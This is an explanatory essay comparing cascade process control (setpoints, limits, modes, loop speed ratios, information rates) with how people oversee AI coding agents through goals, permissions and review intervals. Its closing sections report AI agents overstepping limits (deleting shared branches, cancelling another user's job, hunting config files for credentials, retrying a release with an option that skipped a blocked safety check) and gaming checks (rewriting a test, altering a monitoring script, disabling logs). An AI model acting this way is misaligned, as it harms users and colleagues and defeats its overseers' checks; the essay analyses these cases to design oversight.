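# Setpoints, Limits and Modes: How Slow Layers Command Fast Ones, and Whether People Can Oversee AI the Same Way

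## How a slow layer commands a fast one

In supervisory control, a person or controller directs another controller without choosing its individual actions. The person or controller giving the commands is the slow layer, or outer loop. It acts rarely and sends down a target value, a set of limits and a choice of operating mode. The controller receiving them is the fast layer, or inner loop. It acts many times for each command and works out every movement of the equipment. Power grids, aircraft and chemical plants all run this way. People now use much the same kinds of settings to direct AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

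### One tank, two controllers

Control Guru's *The Cascade Control Architecture*, a tutorial for process engineers, explains the arrangement using a simple tank. Liquid enters through a feed valve at the top and drains by gravity through a hole in the base. The goal is to keep the liquid at a chosen level. The feed comes from a header, a main pipe that also supplies other units in the plant, so its pressure rises and falls as those units open and close their valves.

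The simplest design has a single controller. A sensor measures the level, and the controller compares the reading with the level it has to hold and computes a new valve position from the difference. The cycle repeats a moment later. This is feedback, because the measured result of each action shapes the next one. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of inputs to counteract disturbances so that outputs stay close to their desired values. A disturbance is any influence the controller cannot command, such as the header pressure here. Skogestad includes disturbances in the definition because they are usually the reason a process needs control.

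When the pressure drop across the valve rises, the single controller can partly close the valve and still let in too much liquid. Suppose 50 litres a minute keeps the level steady, and the valve passes this flow when it is 60 per cent open. Flow through a valve grows roughly with the square root of the pressure drop, so a 44 per cent rise in the pressure drop raises the flow by 20 per cent, to 60 litres a minute, though the valve has not moved. If the level is slightly high at that moment, the controller closes the valve by a tenth, from 60 to 54 per cent open. The tank then receives 54 litres a minute, which is still more than the 50 it received before the pressure drop rose.

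To fix this, the engineer fits a flowmeter to the feed line and adds a second controller, which compares the measured flow with a desired flow and moves the valve. The level controller now sets the desired flow instead of the valve position, a change that IEEE's *Level control* also describes for level loops in general. Engineers call this cascade control. When the pressure drop rises by 44 per cent, the flow controller moves the valve from 60 to 50 per cent open, and the tank keeps receiving its 50 litres.

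The 50 litres a minute that the level controller sends down is a setpoint, the value that the fast layer has to reach and hold. The difference between the setpoint and the actual flow is the tracking error. The level controller is the outer controller, and it has a setpoint of its own. According to LibreTexts' *Cascade Control*, a chapter of an open engineering textbook, the user sets the outer loop's setpoint and the outer controller sets the inner loop's.

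A limit is a bound that the fast layer may not cross, whatever its setpoint. Some limits are physical, such as the valve's inability to open beyond 100 per cent. If the pressure drop falls to a quarter of its usual value, a fully open valve passes only about 42 litres a minute and the flow controller cannot increase the flow further, a state called saturation. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) treat frequent saturation as a sign that the valve may be too weak for the disturbances it has to overcome. Other limits are chosen by the designer, such as a separate switch high on the tank wall that cuts the feed before the liquid spills over, even if both controllers have failed.

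A mode is a named way of operating, such as on, off, manual or automatic, that fixes which rules, goals and limits are in force. In manual mode, a person sets the controller's output by hand, and the measurement has no effect on it. In automatic mode, the controller adjusts its output to bring the measurement to a setpoint. A flow controller on remote setpoint takes that setpoint from the level controller instead of from a person. If an operator leaves the level controller in manual, the cascade breaks. The flow controller still holds its flow exactly, but its setpoint no longer responds to the level, so the level drifts.

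The level controller sets only the target flow, and the flow controller adjusts the valve to reach it as the pressure changes. A call for more flow can mean opening the valve a lot, opening it a little or, as Control Guru points out, closing it slightly if the pressure is rising. These choices fall within the flow controller's discretion, the range of actions still open to a fast layer once it has its goal, its limits and its mode. In the tank, that discretion covers a single number between 0 and 100, the valve position.

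### Why engineers keep the interface narrow

Engineers limit a level controller to sending one number, though it could in principle send much more, partly because it detects disturbances too late to be useful. If a tank with a floor of one square metre takes in ten surplus litres a minute, its level rises by about a centimetre a minute. A level sensor can hardly distinguish that from ripples at first, while the flowmeter registers a one-fifth jump in flow almost at once. Control Guru calls the flow an "early warning" variable and sets conditions for choosing one: a sensor must be able to measure it, the same valve must act on both it and the main variable, the troublesome disturbances must show up in it, and it must respond before the main variable does.

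The second loop helps only under those conditions. A partly blocked drain hole raises the level without affecting the feed line, so the flow controller keeps supplying 50 litres a minute as the tank fills. Only the level controller can correct that, by lowering the flow setpoint. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the second loop at least does no harm in such a case, because the process is usually much slower than the controller.

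The narrow interface also lets engineers build and test one layer at a time. The start-up procedure in LibreTexts begins by putting the outer controller in manual, which cuts the inner loop off from it. The engineer then tunes the inner controller as if it were the only one in the plant, puts it back on remote setpoint, and tunes the outer controller through the setpoints it sends. If the engineer tuned the outer controller while the inner loop was still oscillating, it would respond to those oscillations as well as to real disturbances, and its settings would be wrong. Engineers can treat the layers separately only while the inner loop runs several times faster than the outer one.

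All this gives the outer controller's designer a very simple picture of everything below. Let *L* be the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the flow controller and valve together push back against an error. In steady conditions, the flow equals the setpoint multiplied by *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 100, the flow reaches 99 per cent of the setpoint. If a replacement valve responds half as strongly, *L* falls to 50, but the flow still reaches 98 per cent. Most flow controllers also have integral action, which adds up the error over time and keeps correcting until none remains.

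Skogestad calls this independence from the valve "seemingly incredible" and bases a tuning rule on it. The designer of the outer controller assumes that the actual flow matches the requested flow after a short delay. A weaker valve still matters a little because it slows the inner loop, which lengthens this delay. The outer controller does not need a model of the valve, the header or the other units on the line.

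Instead of layers, academic researchers often propose one large controller that optimises everything together and has no setpoints inside it. Skogestad, who openly advocates layers, accepts that in theory such a controller may always do better. However, it needs a detailed model of the whole process, which someone has to build and keep up to date. Skogestad also acknowledges that layers work badly when the tasks do not separate by speed, as in a batch process that never settles. Otherwise, according to Skogestad, essentially all large systems in practice consist of layers connected by setpoints.

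A system can also have more than two layers. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, a composition controller sends a setpoint to a temperature controller, which sends one to a flow controller, which moves the valve. The temperature controller is the fast layer relative to the composition controller and the slow layer relative to the flow controller.

Aircraft follow the same pattern. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) calls it a layered control architecture, in which a complex task is divided among layers that run at different speeds and interact only through defined interfaces. The paper's first example is guidance, navigation and control, the scheme that the Apollo missions used. Guidance plans a path from the current position to the destination. Navigation estimates the craft's position and motion from its own sensors and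 from outside signals such as GPS. Control works the engines and control surfaces to keep the craft stable and on the path. Control has to run at a high rate because an unstable aircraft needs rapid correction, so it is restricted to simple rules that a computer can evaluate in real time. Guidance looks much further ahead and can recompute its plan far less often. It sends a reference path down to control, and control sends the tracking error back up.

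Matni and colleagues find versions of this architecture in robots, the internet, bacteria and human movement, but say that no coherent theory yet explains how to design one. The case for layering therefore rests largely on how often it recurs, how well it works, and the kind of analysis that applies to a flow loop.

### The same settings on an AI agent

Using Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and changing software, closely resembles layered control, with the person as the slow layer and the agent as the fast one. The person types a goal, such as repairing a failing test. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands, choosing each action itself, until it judges the job done.

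Limits can be enforced or instructed. Something outside the fast layer holds an enforced limit in place, like the switch on the tank wall. The fast layer is only told about an instructed limit and must choose to respect it. Anthropic explains in its documentation that the software around the model enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. A permission rule is a standing rule that sets in advance whether a class of actions is allowed, requires asking first, or is forbidden. A sandbox is another enforced limit, which confines the agent's programs to certain files and network connections.

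The mode sets how much the agent may do between contacts with a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the mode as a baseline to which the user adds rules. In manual mode, a person must approve each action through a permission prompt before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, another mode approves file edits automatically, and the bypass mode skips the prompts. A rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including bypass, just as the tank's high-level switch works whether the controllers are in manual or automatic.

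| Setting | In the tank | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | A feed flow of 50 litres a minute | The goal in the prompt |
| Enforced limit | The valve's end stops; the high-level switch | Standing rules; a sandbox; a spending cap |
| Instructed limit | No counterpart | A sentence in the prompt such as "leave the billing code alone" |
| Mode | Manual, automatic, remote setpoint | Manual review, automatic approval of edits, bypass |
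| Discretion | One valve position | Any sequence of actions that the limits permit |

The comparison becomes contestable in the last row. A flow controller cannot misread its setpoint, because the setpoint and the measurement are both numbers in litres a minute and the controller subtracts one from the other. An agent has to interpret a sentence and then plan how to carry out its interpretation. Someone who asks for the failing test to pass presumably wants the program repaired, but an agent could also meet the literal request by rewriting the test.

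Some layered control systems already plan their own routes. In the three-layer scheme of Matni and colleagues, the middle layer receives a mission objective and searches for a path that meets it. In their example, a small robot has to visit a circle in the centre of its space and then the upper right corner. The objective is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order, and the permitted positions are a set of coordinates, so a computer can check any path against both. A goal given to an AI agent in ordinary language usually has no such check, and often the agent itself reports whether it has met the goal.

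This undermines the most useful feature of a cascade. Its designer can assume that the flow will match the level controller's setpoint, because a meter measures the flow and a high-gain loop corrects any deviation. A person who assumes that an agent will do what it was asked has no comparable assurance unless someone independently measures the result.

An experiment with agents in a simulated chemical plant shows where interpretation can introduce error. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) put language-model agents in the operator's place above the plant's ordinary controllers. The agents diagnose faults and send down commands, such as starting a standby pump or changing a setpoint. Eight control loops regulate the process beneath them, and eleven independent safety functions, which the agents cannot bypass, stop the plant if it becomes hazardous. With no intervention, 18 of 20 fault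 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With a check on each proposed action, agents running on three of the four models reduced that number to between 5 and 8. The plant is hypothetical, so the figures do not predict how a real one would perform, but they suggest that an agent can make a useful slow layer. *OperAItor* also describes a danger in the agent's choice of command. An agent may identify the fault correctly and still propose an action that brings the shutdown on sooner, and the control loops would carry out that command just as they would a good one.

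A coding agent interprets instructions in the fast layer, below the person, where there are far more actions and fewer people watching. This raises the question of whether people who oversee AI agents only through goals, limits and permission modes keep real control or leave too much to the agent. Real control means being able to change the outcomes one cares about, in time, by changing a setting. The tank's operator usually has real control over the level, but loses it when the valve saturates or when somebody has left the level controller in manual. Both conditions show on a control panel. A person can have every setting on an agent in order and still lack real control because the agent has understood the goal differently, and only a test of what happens when the settings change would reveal this.

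## Deciding how often to command and how much a command must carry

A setting gives control only if it reaches the fast layer in time to change the outcome, so the designer of a slow layer has to decide how often it will act. The interval between commands should be long enough for the fast layer to settle, since a new command disturbs a layer that is still responding to the last one. It should also be short enough for the slow layer to correct errors before they become serious.

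### How much slower the outer loop has to be

Suppose the tank's flow controller has a time constant of 5 seconds. After a change of setpoint, it closes 63 per cent of the gap within 5 seconds, 86 per cent within 10 and 98 per cent within 20. The level controller also has a time constant, which the designer chooses. If it is 20 seconds, the level controller sets a surplus flow that would correct the level in 20 seconds if it stayed constant, and reduces the surplus as the error shrinks.

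A tank is an integrating process: its level accumulates any surplus inflow and holds steady when the surplus is zero. As the level nears its target, the level controller lowers the flow setpoint, but the flow takes several seconds to follow, so the tank takes in too much in the meantime. If the level controller works too fast, the level overshoots the target and has to come back.

A short calculation gives the size of the overshoot. Let τ be the time constant of the inner loop, *T* that of the outer loop and *e* the error in the level. The error shrinks at the speed with which the surplus raises the level, and the flow controller moves that speed towards *e*/*T* with a lag of τ. Together these give

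τ*T* *e*″ + *T* *e*′ + *e* = 0,

where *e*′ is the rate at which the error changes and *e*″ the rate at which *e*′ changes. The same equation describes a weight on a spring with friction, and Skogestad arrives at it for cascades in general. Its behaviour depends on the damping ratio, ζ = ½√(*T*/τ). If ζ is 1 or more, the level reaches its target without overshooting. If ζ is smaller, the level overshoots by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the original error. With τ at five seconds and a valve that never saturates, the results are:

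| Outer time constant *T* | Ratio *T*/τ | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot | Delay beyond which the swings grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 4 | 1 | None | 27 s |
| 5 s | 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 5.8 s |
| 1.25 s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | 1.3 s |

At the lowest ratio, the level overshoots its target by 44 per cent of the original error, falls 20 per cent short on the way back, overshoots again by 9 per cent, and eventually settles. A pure delay can keep it from settling at all. A slow sensor, or a person who takes time to read a display, makes every correction late, and a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the level the wrong way. A delay of a second and a half is enough to keep the fastest of the three level controllers from settling.

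Published rules of thumb for the ratio cluster just above the threshold of 4. Skogestad recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, warns that loops start to interact and resonate when it is about 3 or less, and cites textbooks that recommend at least 4 or at least 5. *Five Rules*, a list of tuning rules for engineering students, also recommends a factor of five. The ratio can be much larger when the slow layer has a lot to compute. Kungurtsev (2025), in *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems*, puts a factor of ten to a hundred between a real-time layer and the layer above it, which may need minutes or hours to solve its equations.

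Skogestad prefers a ratio of 10 over a ratio of 4 because both time constants can change. The inner loop slows down if the valve weakens, and the outer loop speeds up if the tank responds more strongly than the designer assumed. When both happen, each by a factor of two, a ratio of 4 falls to 1 and the overshoot rises from zero to 16 per cent, while a ratio of 10 falls to 2.5 and the overshoot stays below 2 per cent.

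A large ratio also has a drawback, because each layer uses up part of the available time. With three layers above the five-second flow loop, each ten times slower than the one below, the top layer has a time constant of 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. With a ratio of 4, its time constant is just over five minutes.

In the tank, a poor ratio causes swings that die away, at least while delays are short. If the process runs away by itself, a poor ratio can make the whole system unstable. *Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives an example with two variables. The slow one grows by itself, and the fast one copies it and pushes back twice as hard. If the copying were instantaneous, the slow variable would always return to zero. It still returns if the fast variable's time constant is shorter than the slow one's growth time constant. If it is longer, the pair is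 unstable, even though each part passes its own stability test.

Picallo and colleagues object to separation by speed as a general remedy, because engineers can rarely make the fast layer much faster and have to slow down the outer one instead. They propose sending the fast layer an extra signal that anticipates how its target will move, and they prove that this keeps the combined system stable near its resting point without any minimum ratio between the layers' speeds. The designer then needs a model of how the fast layer's resting point shifts with the slow variable, which a cascade normally doesn't require. The rules of thumb therefore apply to layers that exchange only a setpoint and a measurement.

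### How much a command must carry

A broom balanced on a palm needs constant correction to stay upright, because any lean grows. The data-rate theorem gives the least information that must pass from the sensor to the controller to hold such a process at its target. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of it for linear processes, and *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, extended it to a broad class of nonlinear ones. In the simplest case, the process multiplies any uncorrected error by a factor *a* at every step. If *a* is greater than 1, the controller must receive more than log₂ *a* bits per step, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

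Suppose *a* is 2 and the controller knows only that the error lies within a range one centimetre wide. A step later, the range is two centimetres wide. One bit can tell the controller which half contains the error and so bring the range back to one centimetre. In general, a message of *R* bits distinguishes 2^*R* regions, so the range is multiplied by *a*/2^*R* at each step. It shrinks only if *R* is greater than log₂ *a*. If the error can grow in several independent directions, *R* must be greater than the sum of log₂ *a* over those directions.

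Nair and colleagues also show that the bound is tight by constructing a scheme that comes arbitrarily close to it. The scheme assumes perfect measurements and unlimited computing, and they do not propose it for practical use. In their nonlinear version, the required rate depends on how the process behaves near the chosen setpoint. A broom hanging from the hand returns to rest without correction, while an upright one needs a steady stream of information. Whoever chooses the setpoint therefore also determines how much information the fast layer needs to hold it.

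If a process's error doubles every tenth of a second, an uncorrected error of a micrometre grows to a metre in two seconds. Stabilising the process takes more than ten bits of information a second. A supervisor who chooses one of eight commands each minute sends three bits a minute, or 0.05 bits a second, a two-hundredth of that rate.

Longer messages do not solve the problem. The theorem concerns the average rate, so in principle one message of just over 600 bits each minute would be enough, and Nair and colleagues' scheme does send its information in occasional bursts. But the message would have to describe the error to about 180 decimal places, and any disturbance just after it arrived would double almost 600 times before the next message.

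The supervisor can still choose the target, because picking one of eight positions takes only three bits and the fast layer handles the other 600 or so bits a minute. The robot that Matni and colleagues use as an example works this way. Its top layer divides the space into a 14-by-14 grid and moves the robot up, down, left or right, or leaves it where it is. A choice among five moves carries about 2.3 bits, and the layers below turn it into continuous steering.

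Noise makes the requirement stricter. Sending almost error-free messages over a noisy channel requires spreading each one over a longer time, and a controller cannot wait while the process's error grows. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore measures a channel's capacity more strictly than usual, counting only information that becomes reliable quickly enough to be useful. A channel can have enough capacity by the usual measure and still be unable to stabilise the process.

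Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) reaches a related limit without equations of motion, using a game played on a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in any column. With twelve rows and one column, the regulator has to accept twelve different outcomes. With three columns, it can reduce them to four at best. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety and sums it up as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a press photographer with twenty differently lit and placed subjects needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get even results.

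In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the helmsman can put the wheel in one of fifty positions every second. The speed signals carry at most 0.6 bits a second and the wheel at most 5.6. These controls normally keep ships safe, so Ashby asks the reader to infer an upper limit on the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten them. The limit comes to about 6.3 bits a second.

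Ashby also applied the law to politics, arguing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, though people thought his control was total. He added that the future would have to test this claim. The same chapter explains how a person with so little capacity can still steer a large system. If a controller chooses the target and a perfect regulator obeys, the controller has complete control of the outcome. Any disturbance the regulator fails to suppress acts as noise on the controller's commands.

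Both results assume rather than show that a fast layer will pursue the target it receives. Ashby stipulates a regulator that must obey, and Nair and colleagues design their control law to reach the chosen setpoint. In Ashby's first table, the regulator can force any of three outcomes whatever the disturbance does, so the set of responses that lets it hold the desired outcome would also let it hold either of the other two.

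Measures such as Ashby's count how many messages a receiver can distinguish, but they do not show whether it has understood a message as the person meant it. This limitation matters more for an AI agent than for a flow controller. A 200-word prompt carries far more information than a choice among eight commands, and an agent with many tools can respond to many kinds of trouble, so the arrangement scores well by Ashby's measure. But an agent that has misread its goal will use the same abilities to overcome obstacles on the way to the wrong result.

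### How many actions to allow between commands

Suppose an agent makes one tool call, a single action such as reading a file, every five seconds, and its user reviews the work once an hour. The agent then takes 720 actions between commands. If the user answers only "carry on" or "stop", that carries one bit. Reviewing every action for 20 seconds would take four hours, which would hardly be practical.

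The speed-ratio rule sets a minimum interval between commands. This minimum depends on how long the agent takes to act on a correction and produce a result the user can judge, which may be much longer than one tool call. If the agent needs ten minutes, a ratio of 4 suggests waiting about 40 minutes before changing the goal again. A user who redirects the agent every two minutes is judging half-finished work and may be correcting faults the agent was about to fix.

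To set the upper bound on the time between commands, the user needs to know how fast harm can build up. Suppose the drain in the tank becomes blocked while 50 litres a minute keep coming in. With a floor of one square metre, the level rises five centimetres a minute. If the rim is 30 centimetres above the normal level, the tank overflows after six minutes. A person who adjusts the flow setpoint once an hour cannot prevent this, even if the flow controller follows every command exactly.

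In the worst case, harm starts immediately after a review and continues until somebody stops it. If harm can build up at a rate of at most *r*, the user can accept at most *H* in total, and noticing and stopping a fault takes time *d*, the review interval should be no longer than *H*/*r* − *d*. Suppose a faulty agent could spend 4 dollars a minute on rented computers, the user can afford to lose 100 dollars, and stopping the agent takes five minutes. The longest safe interval is 20 minutes, or 240 actions. With hourly reviews, the loss could reach 260 dollars.

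Some harm grows in proportion to itself, like the error in the data-rate example. Suppose a faulty configuration spreads from one machine, the number of affected machines doubles every ten minutes, and stopping the spread takes five minutes. The number reaches 16 after 40 minutes, so a user who can accept that many has 35 minutes to respond. Accepting twice as many adds only ten minutes. With hourly reviews, the fault could reach about 90 machines before the spread stops.

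These intervals leave no margin for a reviewer to overlook something. Control engineers include a margin when they decide how often a digital controller should run. According to *Five Rules*, the time between its calculations should be less than a fifth of the process's delay or time constant. The rule wasn't derived for people who review agents, but by analogy it would suggest dividing the 25 minutes in which the agent could lose 100 dollars by five. The user would then check every five minutes, or every 60 actions, and have several chances to catch the fault.

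The upper bound can fall below the lower one. In the example, the user should look at least every 20 minutes but wait 40 minutes before changing the goal. Looking at the work does not disturb it, so the user can check every few minutes, stop the agent if something has gone wrong, and otherwise leave the goal alone.

More frequent checks can catch an agent's errors sooner, but they do not make errors less likely. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going beyond what the task authorised, the chance of at least one such error in 720 actions would be about 51 per cent, whether checks came every hour or every five minutes. Checking every five minutes would, however, cut the average time between an error and the next check from 30 minutes to two and a half.

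Some harms happen too fast to prevent at any practical interval between commands. Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures*, study systems whose units share a limited resource, such as homes that draw on the same supply of renewable energy. When total use exceeds the limit, a central coordinator raises the resource's price, and each unit's controller then uses less. Because the coordinator works at least five times more slowly than the local controllers, the units can exceed the limit until the price has risen enough. Dirza and colleagues therefore recommend letting a fast controller override some of the units whenever total use crosses the limit, and leaving the search for the best allocation to the slow layer. An AI agent can likewise exceed a spending limit that a user checks once an hour, which is one reason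 to enforce caps on accumulated effects outside the agent.

A single action can also do all its harm at once, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database or sends a confidential file to a stranger. Ashby's basic model of regulation assumes that the regulator responds before the outcome is settled, as a mouse reaches its hole before the cat strikes. A thermostat can wait until the water has cooled, because it can heat the water again. A review after the fact works the same way, so it suits only harm that somebody can repair. Actions that could do irreparable harm have to be decided on beforehand, through a permission prompt or a standing rule that forbids them.

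The right interval also depends on the agent's permissions. If the user in the spending example lets the agent rent larger machines, and the worst rate of loss rises from $4 to $8 a minute, the longest safe interval falls from 20 minutes to 7.5 minutes.

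## Setting the goal

The tank's level controller commands a flow, which seems an obvious choice because surplus flow raises the level. In most plants the slow layer could command any of several variables, and the choice determines how often it has to send a new command. The designer also has to know whether the fast layer can reach the target, and whether the target is a value to hold or a quantity to push as far as possible. People who give goals to AI agents settle the same questions, often in a single sentence.

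### Which variable to command

Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, starts from a cost that the plant should minimize, such as its running costs minus the value of its products. The loss is the difference between the actual cost and the lowest cost the plant could achieve under the same conditions. To recompute the best settings whenever conditions change, the slow layer would have to detect every disturbance, so Skogestad looks instead for a variable whose best value hardly changes. The fast layer can then hold that variable at a constant setpoint with an acceptable loss, which Skogestad calls self-optimizing control. Similarly, a recipe can give a fixed oven temperature and baking time because the thermostat compensates for a cold kitchen without new instructions from the cook.

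A small chemical reactor shows how a natural choice can go wrong. Substance A flows in and turns into B, the product, which then turns into C, a by-product. If the mixture leaves too soon, little A has reacted, and if it stays too long, most of the B has become C. The concentration of B therefore peaks at a certain residence time, the average time the mixture spends in the reactor. In Skogestad's example, A makes up 80 per cent of the feed, and the peak comes at one second, when 20 per cent of the mixture is B.

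The operator wants as much B as possible, but a controller set to hold B at 20 per cent can lower the share of B when the feed changes. Both reactions in the example run at the same rate, so the share of B after a residence time of *t* seconds is *zt*/(1 + *t*)², where *z* is the share of A in the feed. If *z* falls from 80 to 60 per cent, B still peaks at one second, but at only 15 per cent, so no residence time will produce 20. A controller that lengthens the residence time whenever B is low will go past the peak. B falls to 13.3 per cent at two seconds and 9.6 per cent at four, so each correction increases the error, until the reactor is full. Holding the residence time at one second would keep B at 15 per cent.

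Skogestad compares eight variables that the reactor's operator could hold constant, under five changes in conditions and one error in holding the variable. Holding the residence time constant loses an average of 0.1 percentage points of B, well within the target of 0.5. Holding the ratio of B to A constant loses 0.74, and holding B constant is impossible in several cases. The loss generally does not grow large before a setpoint becomes unreachable, so it gives no warning.

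A suitable variable should have a best value that barely moves when conditions change, be easy to measure and control accurately, and respond strongly to whatever the fast layer adjusts. If there are several such variables, they should not closely track one another. The concentration of B is unsuitable because its best value ranges from 15 to 25 per cent as the feed changes, and because a change in residence time has almost no effect on it near its peak. Any quantity that peaks at the best operating point also responds weakly there, so the thing an operator most wants to maximise tends to make a poor setpoint.

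Intuition is unreliable for choosing which variable to hold constant. When the feed contains some B instead of some C, the ranking almost reverses. Holding the residence time constant now loses 0.81 percentage points, while holding the concentration of A loses only 0.18. Skogestad finds no easy physical explanation for this and recommends calculating the loss for each candidate.

Holding a combination of measurements constant can work better than holding any one of them. *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) gives the example of a gasoline blend in which the octane rating of one ingredient rises from 95 to 97. If the blender keeps the first ingredient's flow at its old best value, the blend costs 0.3 per cent more than the optimum. Keeping the second ingredient's flow constant costs 4.6 per cent more, and keeping the third's constant makes the required octane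 number impossible to reach. Keeping the first flow minus about half of the third flow constant costs nothing extra. With perfect measurements, a combination with no loss always exists for small changes, provided there are as many independent measurements as free inputs and disturbances together. A central bank that holds inflation steady uses one measurement but faces many disturbances, such as oil prices and consumer mood, so Skogestad thinks it unlikely that this policy is always near the best.

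### Whether the fast layer can reach the target

The reactor's controller fails partly because it has no way to report that 20 per cent is out of reach. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (Berkel, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to do this for layers that are designed separately. The lower layer comes with a function, called a contract, that the upper layer can use to check which references the lower one can follow without breaking its constraints. A reference is a setpoint that changes over time, such as a planned route.

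Their example is a self-driving car. A planner chooses a heading and a speed for each second, using a simple model in which the car can change direction instantly. A motion controller then adjusts the steering and acceleration every 20 milliseconds, using a detailed model that includes the forces on the tyres. The controller has to keep the car within two metres of the planned route. Because the planner's model is so simple, it may choose a route that is safe according to that model but that no real car could drive.

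For any proposed route and current state of the car, the contract function gives the smallest total amount by which the motion controller would have to violate its constraints. If the result is zero, the controller can follow the route. The planner multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the score it minimises, so it favours routes the car can drive. Solving the motion controller's equations for every candidate route would take too long on the road, so the controller's designers solve them beforehand for a sample of routes. They then give the planner's designers a lookup table or a neural network that approximates the answers. The planner's designers never see the detailed model, which may be another company's trade secret.

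In the simulation, the car starts at 30 kilometres an hour, 15 metres from the centre of an obstacle and pointing 45 degrees to one side of it. The planner samples 100 routes. Without the contract, it picks one that the car cannot follow, and the car hits the obstacle. With a table of 450 entries, it picks one that takes the car safely past. Every route that the table marked as feasible was feasible, but so were 26.9 per cent of those it marked as infeasible. The table therefore erred on the safe side, ruling out some good routes. It covered a single starting state, and a car in traffic would need a far larger table.

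Berkel and colleagues also prove that if the exact function gives zero, the motion controller can meet every constraint for the whole trip. The proof assumes that the detailed model matches the car, and does not cover the approximate table.

The tank's flow controller could offer a much simpler contract, the largest flow the valve can pass at the current pressure. The level controller could then avoid requesting 50 litres a minute from a valve that can pass only 42. A user has no such function for an AI agent, because nobody can list every goal in advance and compute which ones the agent can meet. The agent can estimate whether it can meet a goal, but the estimate comes from the same model that might misjudge the task.

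### A value to hold or a quantity to maximise

A regulator stops adjusting when its error reaches zero. If the flow controller measures 50 litres a minute against a setpoint of 50, it holds the valve where it is, even though the valve could open further. An optimiser continues until further effort stops helping or it reaches a limit.

Skogestad illustrates the difference with runners. A sprinter over 100 metres runs at maximum effort, so the best strategy lies on a limit and needs no pacing. A marathon runner would collapse at that effort and needs to hold some quantity constant instead. Constant speed is a poor choice on a hilly course and may be impossible to keep up. A constant heart rate works better because the runner then slows automatically on climbs.

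Industrial optimisers often run a process at several limits at once. Skogestad gives the example of a distillation column whose top product is valuable and whose energy is cheap. The most profitable policy is to run the column at its maximum vapour flow and let the product's purity fall to the minimum in the specification, because extra purity earns nothing and the impurity that the customer accepts adds to the quantity sold.

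An agent working on a web service faces a similar choice. Suppose a page takes 260 milliseconds to load and the user writes, "keep response time under 200 ms". The agent might add a database index, measure 180 milliseconds and stop. If the user writes "minimise response time" instead, the agent has reason to keep going. It might reach 140 milliseconds by reusing stored results, then 110 by renting more servers, and then 105 by switching off the logs that engineers use to trace faults.

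Under the first instruction, the agent knows when it has done enough and chooses how to get there. Under the second, it also decides how much money, accuracy or ease of repair to give up for each millisecond. Taken literally, the second instruction sets no limit on what the agent can give up, so the user would have to list a limit for everything else that matters. Skogestad makes a similar point about the performance indicators that managers use, such as the time a company takes to respond to an order. Minimising them would mean overspending, so a company should hold each one near a value that successful competitors achieve.

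An agent given a target to hold can still choose a bad solution. A blank page might load in five milliseconds, which satisfies an instruction to reach a target load time as well as an instruction to minimise it. But when an ordinary repair is enough to reach the target, the agent has less reason to look for something drastic. That advantage disappears if the target is unreachable. Suppose the network alone takes 30 milliseconds and the user asks for less than 20. The error never reaches zero, so the agent has as much reason to keep going as an optimiser would. Similarly, a flow controller keeps opening its valve until it is fully open if the header cannot supply the setpoint flow. A user who is unsure whether a target is reachable can tell the agent to stop at a certain cost and report how close it came.

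Agents also break an assumption behind Skogestad's four requirements. A flow controller can change the flowmeter's reading only by changing the flow, but an agent with access to the monitoring script could change how the script measures response time. A good target for an agent must therefore meet a fifth requirement, that only the intended work can change the measurement.

### Goals in words

Many goals that people give agents contain no number. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes cases adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's own machine and some on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user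 may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, a group of shared computers, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. If the cluster was running 200 jobs, singling out one would take just under eight bits of information, and "my job" provides them only if the user has exactly one job running. If the user has three, the agent can't work out from the request which one to cancel, so it has to ask or guess.

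Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. It treats honest mistakes separately, as when an agent wrongly believes that a shared resource exists only for testing. Some of the overeager cases did not depend on vague instructions. In two of them, the agent treated a barrier as a technical problem to solve. One agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another retried a software release that a safety check had blocked, using an option that skipped the check.

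Anthropic's remedy is a second model that checks the riskier actions before they run. Its instructions say that the user has authorised only what they stated, and that anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, a request to clean up branches does not cover deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic gives the checker the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

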